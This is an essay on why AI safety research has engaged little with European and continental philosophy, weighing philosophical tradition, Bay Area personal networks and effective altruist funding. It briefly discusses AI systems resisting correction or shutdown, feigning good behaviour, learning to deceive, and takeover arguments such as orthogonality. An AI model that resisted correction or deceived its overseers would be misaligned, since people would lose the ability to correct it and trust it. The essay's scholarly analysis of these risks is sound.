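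They bring in intentions mainly because artefacts can malfunction. A stopped clock obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does, and it counts as broken only because somebody meant it to tell the time. Critics can reply that a heart also malfunctions, although nobody designed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still no widely accepted theory of function that covers both biology and engineering. Modern AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because engineers choose what a neural network is for but leave most of its structure to training.

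Design for values extends this interest in engineering to ethics. Its supporters want engineers to consider values such as privacy and safety from the start of a project. Three philosophers then at Delft, Jeroen van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and Ibo van de Poel, edited a handbook on it in 2015. The approach has much in common with value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman developed in the United States.

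Van de Poel and Kroes also proposed a test for whether an artefact embodies a value. Its designers must have made it for the sake of that value, and using it properly must promote the value. By this test, a sea dike embodies safety. Someone could kill with a bread knife, but it doesn't embody killing because nobody designed it for that.

AI systems complicate the test because they can change after their designers have finished. Umbrello and van de Poel warned in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (2021) that machine learning can "disembody" the values designers put into a system. For example, a company might design a recruitment program to be fair, but the program might learn from past hiring decisions to favor men.

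### Dutch and AI safety work on the same problems

Alignment researchers draw a similar distinction between giving an AI the wrong objective and the AI learning a different objective from the one it was given. Van de Poel's terms can describe a system losing a good value, but they are less suited to describing one that acquires a bad value. If a system embodies only what its designers intended, then a system that has learned to deceive people doesn't embody deceit. He accepts that AI systems can acquire undesirable properties, but alignment researchers would still need another word for the ones they fear most.

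Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* is the closest counterpart to this work. He asks whether an AI should follow people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, while van de Poel asks how to tell whether a system embodies a given value. A developer would need to answer both questions. *Minds and Machines* accepted Gabriel's paper in August 2020, eight days after accepting one in which van de Poel applied his test to AI, so neither author had much chance to use the other's published work.

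Meaningful human control is the Dutch idea closest to AI safety. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase, and *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned it into a philosophical account with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons. The tracing condition requires its behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. A drone that bombs a hospital because it can't distinguish hospitals from barracks fails the tracking condition. If nobody who built or launched it knew about this weakness, it fails the tracing condition too.

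Much alignment research is an attempt to meet something like the tracking condition in systems whose workings nobody fully understands. The tracing condition concerns responsibility, to which alignment researchers have given less attention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that an AI was not under meaningful human control if nobody was in a position to answer for it, even if it behaved perfectly.

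In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) extended the idea to systems that change over time. He wants people to be able to monitor and reverse these changes, for example by having an AI store earlier versions of itself. Alignment researchers similarly want an AI to let people correct it or switch it off, which they call corrigibility. But many of them expect a capable AI to resist, because it is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody changes that goal, so stored versions are useful only if the current system lets people restore them.

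Van de Poel mentions Bostrom's fear that AI will take over, but calls it unrealistic for the foreseeable future. He sees more reason to worry about AI that isn't intelligent enough for its tasks, though progress since 2023 has made that judgement look dated. His recommendation doesn't depend on that judgement, because people who expect no takeover can still want AI systems that humans can correct.

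They disagree more deeply about whether AI should do its own moral reasoning. Van de Poel argues that nobody understands human moral abilities well enough to reproduce them, and that adding them would make AI systems more complex and so produce more unintended consequences. Anthropic has moved partway toward such reasoning with its Claude models. According to *How political blinders hinder thought*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a leaked document shows Anthropic trying to give Claude reasons for behaving well instead of relying on fixed rules. Van de Poel's objection applies directly to this method, but an alignment researcher could reply that fixed rules also have unintended consequences, especially in unforeseen situations.

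### Citations in both directions

The Dutch authors do read some AI safety work, mostly its famous books. Franssen, van de Poel, Santoni de Sio and a fourth author published a revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry in July 2026. It has one sentence on the fear that AI could endanger humanity's survival, citing Bostrom and Stuart Russell. The entry also cites a paper on AI deception by Christian Tarsney, who used to work at an Oxford institute with close links to effective altruism.

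AI safety writers show even less sign of using Dutch work. None of the three authors cited in the philosophy part of *Gradual Disempowerment*'s literature review is Dutch, although van de Poel's account of AI as part of systems of machines, people and institutions is relevant to the paper's subject. One literature review can't establish a pattern, but in the known cases, AI safety's treatment of Dutch work looks more like its neglect of Jonas and Ellul than its use of Bostrom.

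Defenders of the split explanation could reply that the Dutch group worked on different problems. Its members wrote mainly about weapons, cars and medical devices that already existed or soon would, while AI safety writers worried about machines more capable than any human. Public research money and the demands of applied ethics posts may have encouraged this choice. The reply is plausible, but it attributes the isolation to subject matter rather than philosophical tradition. European philosophers who wrote about superintelligence provide a way to test it.

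### Vincent Müller and two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller, a German philosopher, had close contact with the AI safety field. He worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and edited the 2012 issue of *Minds and Machines* in which Bostrom presented the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He and Bostrom also surveyed AI experts, whose answers suggested a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040–50.

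Müller later moved to Eindhoven, where he and his doctoral student Michael Cannon criticised the argument that Bostrom had made famous. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. An AI of any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

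They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't obviously help. If the word always means general intelligence, the second premise is open to doubt. Humans can question their own goals, and a person brought up to count grains of sand might one day wonder why. A machine that surpassed humans in every mental ability should be able to question its goals too.

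Suppose instead that "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence. DeepMind's program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program like this would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think this far beyond the game would never go on to ask whether winning at Go is important. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning.

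They say that badly designed or used instrumental AI could still do enormous damage, that they may have made a mistake, and that the stakes justify further research.

### Häggström's reply

Within months, Häggström (2021) wrote a detailed reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he couldn't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

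He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but says it would need a standard by which to judge the goal. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers protecting ecosystems instead. Because it still wants paperclips, it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and would nearly always keep the old one. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the first machine will start protecting ecosystems, and the first machine accepts for the sake of the paperclips.

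Müller and Cannon complain that their opponents assume a Go machine can think of killing everyone but not of why killing is bad. Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and because it is intelligent, it will decide that the moon isn't. If "bad" means "leads to fewer victories at Go", the machine can consider whether killing everyone is bad and correctly decide that it isn't.

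This answer assumes that "bad" has no meaning independent of the machine's goals. Häggström recognises that moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, would object. But he points out that such truths could make a superintelligent machine safe only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them and discovering them would lead it to act on them. He calls the combination of moral realism and these two conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but admits that if it were, it would defeat most of his reply, which assumes that machines can have stable final goals. Even then people might not be safe, because the true morality could favour replacing them with beings that feel more pleasure.

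Häggström's final point is that a risk requires only a probability. Someone might think that the Tall Order has a 50% chance of being true, that there is no danger if it is true, and that the risk is 20% if it is false. Their estimate of the overall risk would still be 10%, roughly Häggström's own estimate for the next hundred years.

Müller and Cannon seem right that the argument needs a further premise, that intelligence doesn't reliably make an agent want to do what is right. They considered adding a premise like this but thought it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. That seems wrong, because the thesis is about what an agent pursues, not what it believes. An AI could know that turning people into paperclips is immoral and do it anyway. The premise is controversial, but Häggström only needs it to have a reasonable chance of being true.

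### What the exchange shows about uptake

Cannon also posted about the paper on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, and asked readers to find mistakes. The first commenter praised him for asking for criticism, then objected that most people who worry about AI think it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. The authors accepted that their version of the premise might be too strong. Another commenter, a moral realist, defended the orthogonality thesis by distinguishing an AI's goals from its beliefs about ethics. Another cited Hitler and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, as evidence that generally intelligent beings can pursue very different goals for a long time.

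Müller, an analytic philosopher in Eindhoven, criticised a central argument of AI safety, and people in the field answered him carefully, as we would expect if the analytic–continental split explains the field's isolation. Müller and Cannon thank Häggström and Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, for comments on drafts, and Häggström thanks Armstrong and Müller in turn.

Müller's colleagues in Eindhoven included other analytic philosophers of technology, but AI safety writers seem to have used their work much less than his. Tradition and location cannot explain the difference, because his colleagues shared both with him. Unlike most of them, he wrote about superintelligence and had worked with Bostrom. To separate these two possible causes, we would need a similar critic who wrote about superintelligence but had no ties to Oxford.

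Sven Nyholm and John Danaher may come closer. Nyholm, a Swedish philosopher who taught at Eindhoven and now works in Munich, has argued that many supposed gaps in responsibility for the actions of AI disappear if we think of people and machines as collaborators, with the people in charge. He has also questioned the assumption, which he attributes to Bostrom and Russell, that more control over AI is always better. He thinks that the more closely a robot resembles a person, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it. He co-wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which has a section on the singularity and value alignment.

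Danaher, who teaches law in Galway, engaged with Bostrom early, but he is a poor test of whether location matters because Ireland isn't on the continent. In 2015 he compared Bostrom's warning about AIs that feign good behaviour with the religious view that God may have reasons for allowing evil that humans can't see. Someone who fully accepts Bostrom's warning can't count any good behaviour as evidence that an AI is safe, just as a believer who holds the religious view can't count any evil as evidence against God. Researchers who can inspect an AI's internal workings have a partial answer, since they don't have to rely on behaviour alone.

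Both men argued clearly and explicitly about the field's own questions, but neither seems to have received a reply as detailed as Häggström's to Müller and Cannon. If so, Müller's personal ties may help explain the difference, though his criticism also addressed the main argument for worrying about AI more directly.

### Decision theorists and functional decision theory

AI safety is also distant from analytic philosophers who don't study technology. Decision theory is a thoroughly analytic subject and one of Yudkowsky's main interests. He and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, developed functional decision theory as a successor to his timeless decision theory. MacAskill begins *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) by observing that many rationalists take the theory very seriously but academic decision theorists don't. MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, so he wasn't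 writing as an outsider.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a German decision theorist at Edinburgh, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and then explained his objections in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. According to Schwarz, an agent following their theory asks what would happen if the theory recommended an act, rather than what would happen if she performed it. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, she may see $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other. Under the theory, she should leave the $1,000, because if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and not put the $1 million in the box.

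Schwarz thinks this is bad advice and gives blackmail as an example. A man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. According to the theory, he should refuse, because people known to refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed, so it is too late to prevent the blackmail.

Even as a general policy, refusing is better only if blackmailers judge people very accurately. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and blackmailers always target people who would pay but mistakenly target people who would refuse with probability *e*. Payers lose $1 each, and refusers lose an average of $100,000 × *e*. Refusing is cheaper only if blackmailers target fewer than one in 100,000 refusers. If they demanded $50,000, refusing would be cheaper as long as they targeted fewer than half of refusers. Some of the intuitive force of Schwarz's example probably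 comes from the tiny payment.

Another of his examples is harder to answer. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he is glad to exist and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If following the theory meant having no children, he would probably never have been born. Under the theory, he should therefore have children and be miserable, although his decision can't affect whether he was born.

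Schwarz also found a technical gap. The theory is a mathematical procedure with a fixed output for each problem, so asking what would happen if it gave a different one is like asking what would follow if 7 were an even number. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they couldn't yet say how to calculate the answer.

He prefers to keep standard decision theory and change what agents care about. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences adds them together. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. She therefore has a reason to stay silent and none to confess.

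Schwarz recommended that the journal ask for major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He insists that this wasn't because its authors were outsiders, and says that leading philosophy journals reject more than 95% of submissions. He also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't mentioned similar proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, both analytic philosophers. Their failure to cite close predecessors in their own favourite subject makes Yudkowsky's earlier omission of Dupuy look less like prejudice against French thought.

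Rationalists answered Schwarz. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, called some of his claims unfair and others wrong. A commenter on his blog relayed another argument from the forum, that someone who seems to face blackmail may only be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz remained unconvinced. The two groups could clearly discuss the theory, but they did so mostly on blogs and forums, where academic decision theorists get little credit for taking part.

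### Philosophers who dismiss AI, and those who joined

Many philosophers have shown little interest in alignment. In December 2025, *How political blinders hinder thought* complained about a discussion of the Anthropic document on the philosophy site Daily Nous. In the most popular comment, someone called the subject pointless because AIs aren't agents, and told people to stop repeating "tech bro talking points". The author replied that a system can do harm, for example by encouraging suicide, whether or not it is an agent. Another commenter said that philosophers were curious about AI's effects on humanity and the environment, not about questions that were good for business.

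In August 2026 a contributor to Leiter Reports (2026), a widely read philosophy blog, accused AI enthusiasts of ignoring the social side of philosophy. The contributor was attacking the use of AI for philosophical research, not AI safety, but expressed a similar hostility. Blog posts and anonymous comments are poor evidence of what most philosophers think, but they suggest that politics and dislike of the technology industry can put philosophers off AI safety, even those with analytic training.

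If most analytic philosophers are also distant from AI safety, the split explains less of the field's isolation. In an invented example, 1% of analytic philosophers and 0.1% of continental philosophers have a working relationship with the field. Analytic philosophers are then ten times as likely to be involved, but 99% of them still aren't, compared with 99.9% of continental philosophers. Tradition therefore can't be the main reason a typical philosopher has nothing to do with AI safety.

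Defenders of the explanation can reply that the exceptions matter most. Philosophers such as Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and Carlsmith helped decide what the field discussed, and all four are analytic. David Chalmers, who published a long analysis of the singularity in 2010, is also analytic. More recent recruits fit the pattern too. Amanda Askell, who shapes Claude's character at Anthropic, has a doctorate in philosophy from New York University. Daily Nous (2025) reports that Eleos AI, which the philosophers Robert Long and Patrick Butlin run, carried out part of Anthropic's first welfare assessment of a Claude model.

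This reply has some force, but less than the list of names suggests. If ten philosophers had joined AI safety at random from the population in Bourget and Chalmers's surveys, about 80% of whom were analytic, the chance that all ten would be analytic is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. With 20 philosophers it would be about 1%, so a long enough list would be hard to attribute to chance. But the calculation assumes that each philosopher joined independently, and these didn't. Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and Carlsmith all studied or worked at Oxford, where a philosopher who became interested in AI risk could easily interest others.

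## Personal networks in the San Francisco Bay Area

According to the network explanation, people and ideas entered AI safety through friends, shared houses, offices and online forums, above all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and outsiders of every tradition went unread. If most people came to the field through someone they already knew, as many did at Oxford, its neglect of European philosophers may have little to do with their philosophy. We would then expect AI safety researchers to also overlook computer scientists and analytic philosophers they have no ties to, and to be willing to listen to a phenomenologist who is already a friend.

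### Hiring, publishing and admission

According to Transformer, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles only live with, date and talk online with people in those circles. Academics often marry each other too, but they are spread across thousands of universities, while AI safety's funders and researchers share a small number of buildings in a few cities.

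These ties save time in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger but can just message someone he knows. If judging a stranger's work took a day, a hundred applications would occupy one member of a small team for about five months. Work written in an unfamiliar style would take even longer to judge, so an employer with nothing against continental philosophy could have a practical reason to pass over continental philosophers.

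Publishing habits have a similar effect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Many researchers post their findings on LessWrong instead. When David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't use academic venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

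Authors who skip peer review also miss comments from strangers. A referee can recommend a book that none of the author's friends has heard of, much as Schwarz told Yudkowsky and Soares about Gauthier and Fisher. *An Alignment Journal*, which announces a planned journal for the field, describes peer review in alignment research as "particularly fragmented".

The AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is more selective than LessWrong. When its guide for newcomers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, appeared in 2021, only 50 to 100 members could post without review. Working on alignment professionally wasn't enough to qualify for membership, which the team would probably offer only after several existing members had become excited about a person's work. Non-members can submit work to the forum for review, or post it on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes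 it to the forum. The guide names seven organisations that support alignment research, including Bostrom's institute in Oxford and DeepMind in London but none in continental Europe.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a machine learning academic described trying to join the forum. The academic applied three times and reached the forum's team only when an acquaintance made enquiries. The team refused membership, even though the forum had published a review of interpretability research that the academic co-wrote. The academic had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to join the forum, and warned that the forum could look like an "old boys' club".

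A team member apologised and said that going through an acquaintance had probably slowed things down, because the team usually answers messages sent through the site within a day. Members decide which posts the forum displays, so the team invites only people it trusts. Nearly all the researchers it consulted at the start had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum. The defence is reasonable, but it confirms that admission depends on insiders' trust. The applicant also had relevant expertise and a co-author on the forum, which a philosopher in Vienna would probably lack.

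An introduction matters less for getting into a training programme. The best-known programme, MATS, pairs newcomers with mentors and has offices in Berkeley and London. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. But it is for people at the start of their careers, so it does little to bring in established philosophers.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in the journal First Monday, is the nearest thing to an ethnography of the field. An epistemic culture is a group's way of producing knowledge and deciding what to accept. They looked at forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that in AI safety, building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a university club,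 reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. She could do all this without hearing of Jonas, or of most living analytic philosophers.

### Computer scientists outside the network

The network explanation would gain support if AI safety were also distant from researchers unconnected to continental philosophy. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased decisions, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They selected 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then examined who wrote with whom, leaving out authors with a single paper.

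They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field, either AI safety or AI ethics. Their figures imply about 2.8 collaborations within AI safety and 2.1 within AI ethics for every one between the fields. If the same researchers had chosen partners at random, only about 51% of collaborations would have been within a single field.

Part of this gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors, who share at least one paper, tend to get the same classification. The researchers tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the effect.

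Their best-known figure is also weak evidence of a divide. In the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors. The researchers traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking people in AI safety to people in AI ethics, and 88.1% of these ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Most research networks depend on a few prolific people in this way. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs from different fields were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

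AI safety and AI ethics researchers often work on the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and both study how machines could learn human values. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Three quarters of the AI ethics papers and 60% of the AI safety papers never referred to the other field.

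These percentages have no baseline, and most papers on any subject probably say little about a neighbouring one. A language model also did the classifying. The researchers checked 272 of its judgements but changed some of their own after reading its reasons, which may have inflated the final agreement. Still, the results suggest that sharing a problem isn't enough to make researchers engage with each other, which fits the neglect of Jonas and Ellul.

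Neither study settles whether personal networks or philosophical traditions keep people in AI safety and AI ethics apart, because the analytic–continental split may also divide the two fields. Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics partly to critical theory, citing an article on Foucault as support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the study of the communities to sociologists and anthropologists.

Some academic computer scientists who specialize in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, ignore academic venues and reinvent existing methods. This is a cleaner comparison because both groups write code and run experiments, so the analytic–continental split can't explain the distance between them. However, only a few people have made these complaints, and AI safety is far from cut off from computer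 science. Roytburg and Miller's collection includes 2,874 papers purely on AI safety, mostly from mainstream conferences.

Some of the distance was also the academics' choice. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that they used to be as suspicious of AI safety researchers as people are of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Such suspicion would have made safety researchers rely more on people they already knew.

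### London, Oxford and the continent

The Bay Area was never the field's only centre. Bostrom's institute was in Oxford, and DeepMind began in London. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, is also in London and now runs a £27 million programme of alignment grants. Dupuy spent years at Stanford without getting AI safety researchers' attention, so living near them isn't enough. The network explanation is therefore more plausible as a claim about personal ties than as one about the Bay Area.

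Oxford is another example of how personal ties can bring alignment research into academic philosophy. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, a paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Dale and Saad question whether human preferences are the right target for AI at all, since some people are sadists. They cite Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, two Bay Area alignment researchers. But Oxford is one of the world's largest centres of analytic philosophy, so the analytic–continental split would explain this contact as well as personal ties do.

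AI safety groups on the European continent are a better test of whether proximity leads researchers to engage with continental philosophy, because they have philosophers of both traditions nearby. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, worked at Bostrom's institute before leading a research group at the Center for Theoretical Study in Prague. The centre has long had ties to the archive of Jan Patočka, a Czech phenomenologist who studied with Husserl and wrote about technological civilisation. Yet the philosophy part of the paper's literature review leaves him out. Kulveit had co-authors elsewhere, so the choice wasn't his alone, but the review looks more like one written in Oxford or Berkeley than in Prague.

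There are also groups in Berlin, such as the KIRA Center, and in Paris, such as the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. They work mainly on policy, technical research and training, and there is little sign that they have drawn in local philosophers. Because Berlin has many analytic philosophers, their absence from groups there would count slightly against the split explanation. But a policy group has less use for philosophers than a research institute does, and a few informal contacts could easily go unrecorded.

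### A phenomenologist on LessWrong

Gordon Worley has written about alignment on LessWrong for years and is interested in continental philosophy. According to *G Gordon Worley III*, his entry in the PhilPeople directory of philosophers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky introduced him to existential risk in the early 2000s. He used to side with analytic philosophers and thought talk of "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, was nonsense. He later changed his mind, and now says his work owes more to Kierkegaard, Hegel, Schopenhauer, Husserl and Sartre than to Hume, Russell and Wittgenstein. He founded the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute to develop this approach.

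Worley's main project was a formal definition of alignment. He began with decision theory, which represents an agent's preferences by a utility function, a number for each outcome. On his first definition, an AI is aligned if it likes an outcome *y* at least as much as *x* whenever humanity does:

U<sub>humanity</sub>(x) ≤ U<sub>humanity</sub>(y) implies U<sub>AI</sub>(x) ≤ U<sub>AI</sub>(y)

He rejected this because people's preferences are often inconsistent, and no utility function can represent such preferences. Comparing preferences directly avoids that problem, but a person and an AI each know an outcome only through their own experience of it, so they never compare quite the same *x* and *y*.

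Worley therefore replaced outcomes with what Husserl called noemata, the objects of experience as someone experiences them. His final definition requires the AI's preferences to match its model of what people want, and people's model of the AI's preferences to match what they want. The first condition prevents an AI from qualifying by deceiving people, and the second lets people tell whether it qualifies.

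The second condition is a useful addition, but it doesn't depend on Husserl, since a decision theorist could also say that each agent has its own model of the world. Worley's version assumes that any AI with general intelligence would be conscious, which many people in the field would reject.

Readers gave Worley a fair hearing. One LessWrong commenter had expected to dislike part of the series but enjoyed it and found it rigorous, while another had to read carefully to follow it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was sceptical of his views on qualia but thought the subject promising, and another asked him to explain alignment as if to a five-year-old. In *The World as Phenomena*, Worley explained phenomenology from the beginning because he suspected he would otherwise "lose everyone". He also warned in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*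 (2018) that his approach could attract cranks whom the mathematics of decision theory keeps out.

Worley could also write in a more familiar style. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), he argued that trusting an unsafe AI is much worse than rejecting a safe one, so researchers should choose the assumptions least likely to make them trust a design that fails. Suppose Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only one who eats pie. Both can have what they want, but an AI that believed the Golden Rule was a moral fact might reason that because Alice wants others to go without cake, she should go without it too. Worley concluded that designers should leave an AI uncertain whether moral facts exist, so that it can learn from what people want. He cites Husserl and Husserl's teacher Franz Brentano, but most of his references are to analytic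 philosophers and people in AI safety.

In November 2026 Worley was still posting on LessWrong, where he had more than 12,000 points of "karma", the site's measure of readers' approval. But he also writes about Buddhism and personal development, so the score is weak evidence of what readers think of his phenomenology. He describes his institute as dormant, and says in the collected series, *Phenomenological AI Alignment*, that he no longer necessarily endorses everything he wrote. There is no obvious sign that other alignment researchers have adopted his noemata.

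Worley's ties seem to have brought him readers but not followers. The network explanation predicts that people in the community would read him, while the analytic–continental split can explain why he gained no followers. But most one-person research programmes attract no followers, including those built on decision theory, and Worley changed his own mind about some of his work. His case is therefore better evidence that the rationalist community will listen to a phenomenologist than that it rejects phenomenology.

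Husserl has also reached researchers working on alignment through human–computer interaction, a field where researchers have used phenomenology since the 1980s. Su and Wang (2026), who work in that field at Stanford and ETH Zürich, propose an "AI phenomenology" that studies both how people experience using an AI system and how well the system performs. They trace it from Husserl through the postphenomenology of Ihde and Verbeek. Working with computers in the Bay Area evidently doesn't deter people from reading Husserl, and whether their colleagues already read him may matter more.

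### Shared taste as the origin of the network

Defenders of the split explanation can object that people choose their friends. Transformer reports that many of the field's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join. These people liked the ideas before they met the community. Ahmed and her colleagues likewise describe communities that formed around shared ideas. If a taste for analytic philosophy brought these people together, the split still causes the isolation, through their friendships.

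The shared taste seems to have been narrower than a taste for analytic philosophy. Yudkowsky's admirers like decision theory, science and speculation about the distant future, but many analytic philosophers like none of these. Even academic decision theorists remained outside the network. A shared taste for Yudkowsky's subjects could therefore explain the isolation without the analytic–continental split.

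If friendship alone decided who joined a field, its founders' intellectual preferences would also tend to fade. Suppose the founders are all analytic philosophers, every recruit is a friend of someone in the previous wave, and 90% of each person's philosophical friends belong to their own tradition. Continental philosophers would then make up 10% of the first wave of recruits, 18% of the second and 24% of the third. The rise would be slower if friendships across traditions were rarer. If continental philosophers' share stayed near zero over many waves, AI safety would probably still be deterring or rejecting them, and its founders' friendships would not be enough to explain their absence.

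The network explanation is weakest for the famous critics of technology. Anders, Jonas and Ellul all died between 1992 and 1994, before Yudkowsky founded his institute, so nobody in AI safety could have hired them or lived with them. Their books could reach the field only through someone who had read them, and whether someone in the field had read Jonas probably depended heavily on what they had studied. For these authors, the lack of ties is largely one way the difference in tradition took effect. The network explanation works better for living analytic philosophers, such as Müller's colleagues in Eindhoven, whom people in AI safety could have contacted.

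## Effective altruist funding

Many people in these networks drew their salaries from the same few donors. On the funding explanation, effective altruist donors paid for one kind of philosophy, and other philosophers either shifted their work towards what the donors funded or stayed away. If this is the main cause, AI safety's isolation should have begun, or at least deepened, when the money arrived. Philosophers who didn't need the money should also have stayed outside the field, whatever their tradition.

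### The size and direction of the money

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, puts Coefficient Giving's grants for reducing AI risk at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. Transformer attributes the dominance of such donors partly to a lack of alternatives, since US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment.

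Most of the large grants pay for technical work. Coefficient Giving describes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive people. It also gave $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, a grant it approved 12 days after the first conversation. It can evidently seek help from a whole discipline it considers useful, but it mentions no similar effort to involve philosophers.

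Coefficient Giving has also employed philosophers. Carlsmith, for example, was on its staff until 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Donors may therefore have influenced the field's philosophy more through a few salaries than through grants to university departments.

### Grants to philosophers

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to Millwood (2024). The other identifiable grants to philosophers are much smaller. Open Philanthropy gave $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, for a philosophy fellowship, a technical workshop and competition prizes. Ben Levinstein of the University of Illinois, the only individual researcher named in these Open Philanthropy grants, received one grant for work on alignment and another to develop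 a course. Good Ventures lists a grant for Jared Moore's course on the philosophy of AI at the University of Washington.

| Recipient | Country | Amount | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Britain | Over $20 million | Analytic, where philosophical |
| Center for AI Safety: fellowship, workshop and prizes | United States | $1,433,000 | Unknown |
| University of Illinois: Levinstein's research | United States | $80,000 | Analytic |
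| University of Illinois: Levinstein's course | United States | $58,141 | Analytic |
| University of Washington: Moore's course | United States | $15,524 | Unclear |

The American grants add up to less than $1.6 million. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety. Even the $20 million for Oxford was only partly for philosophy. Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

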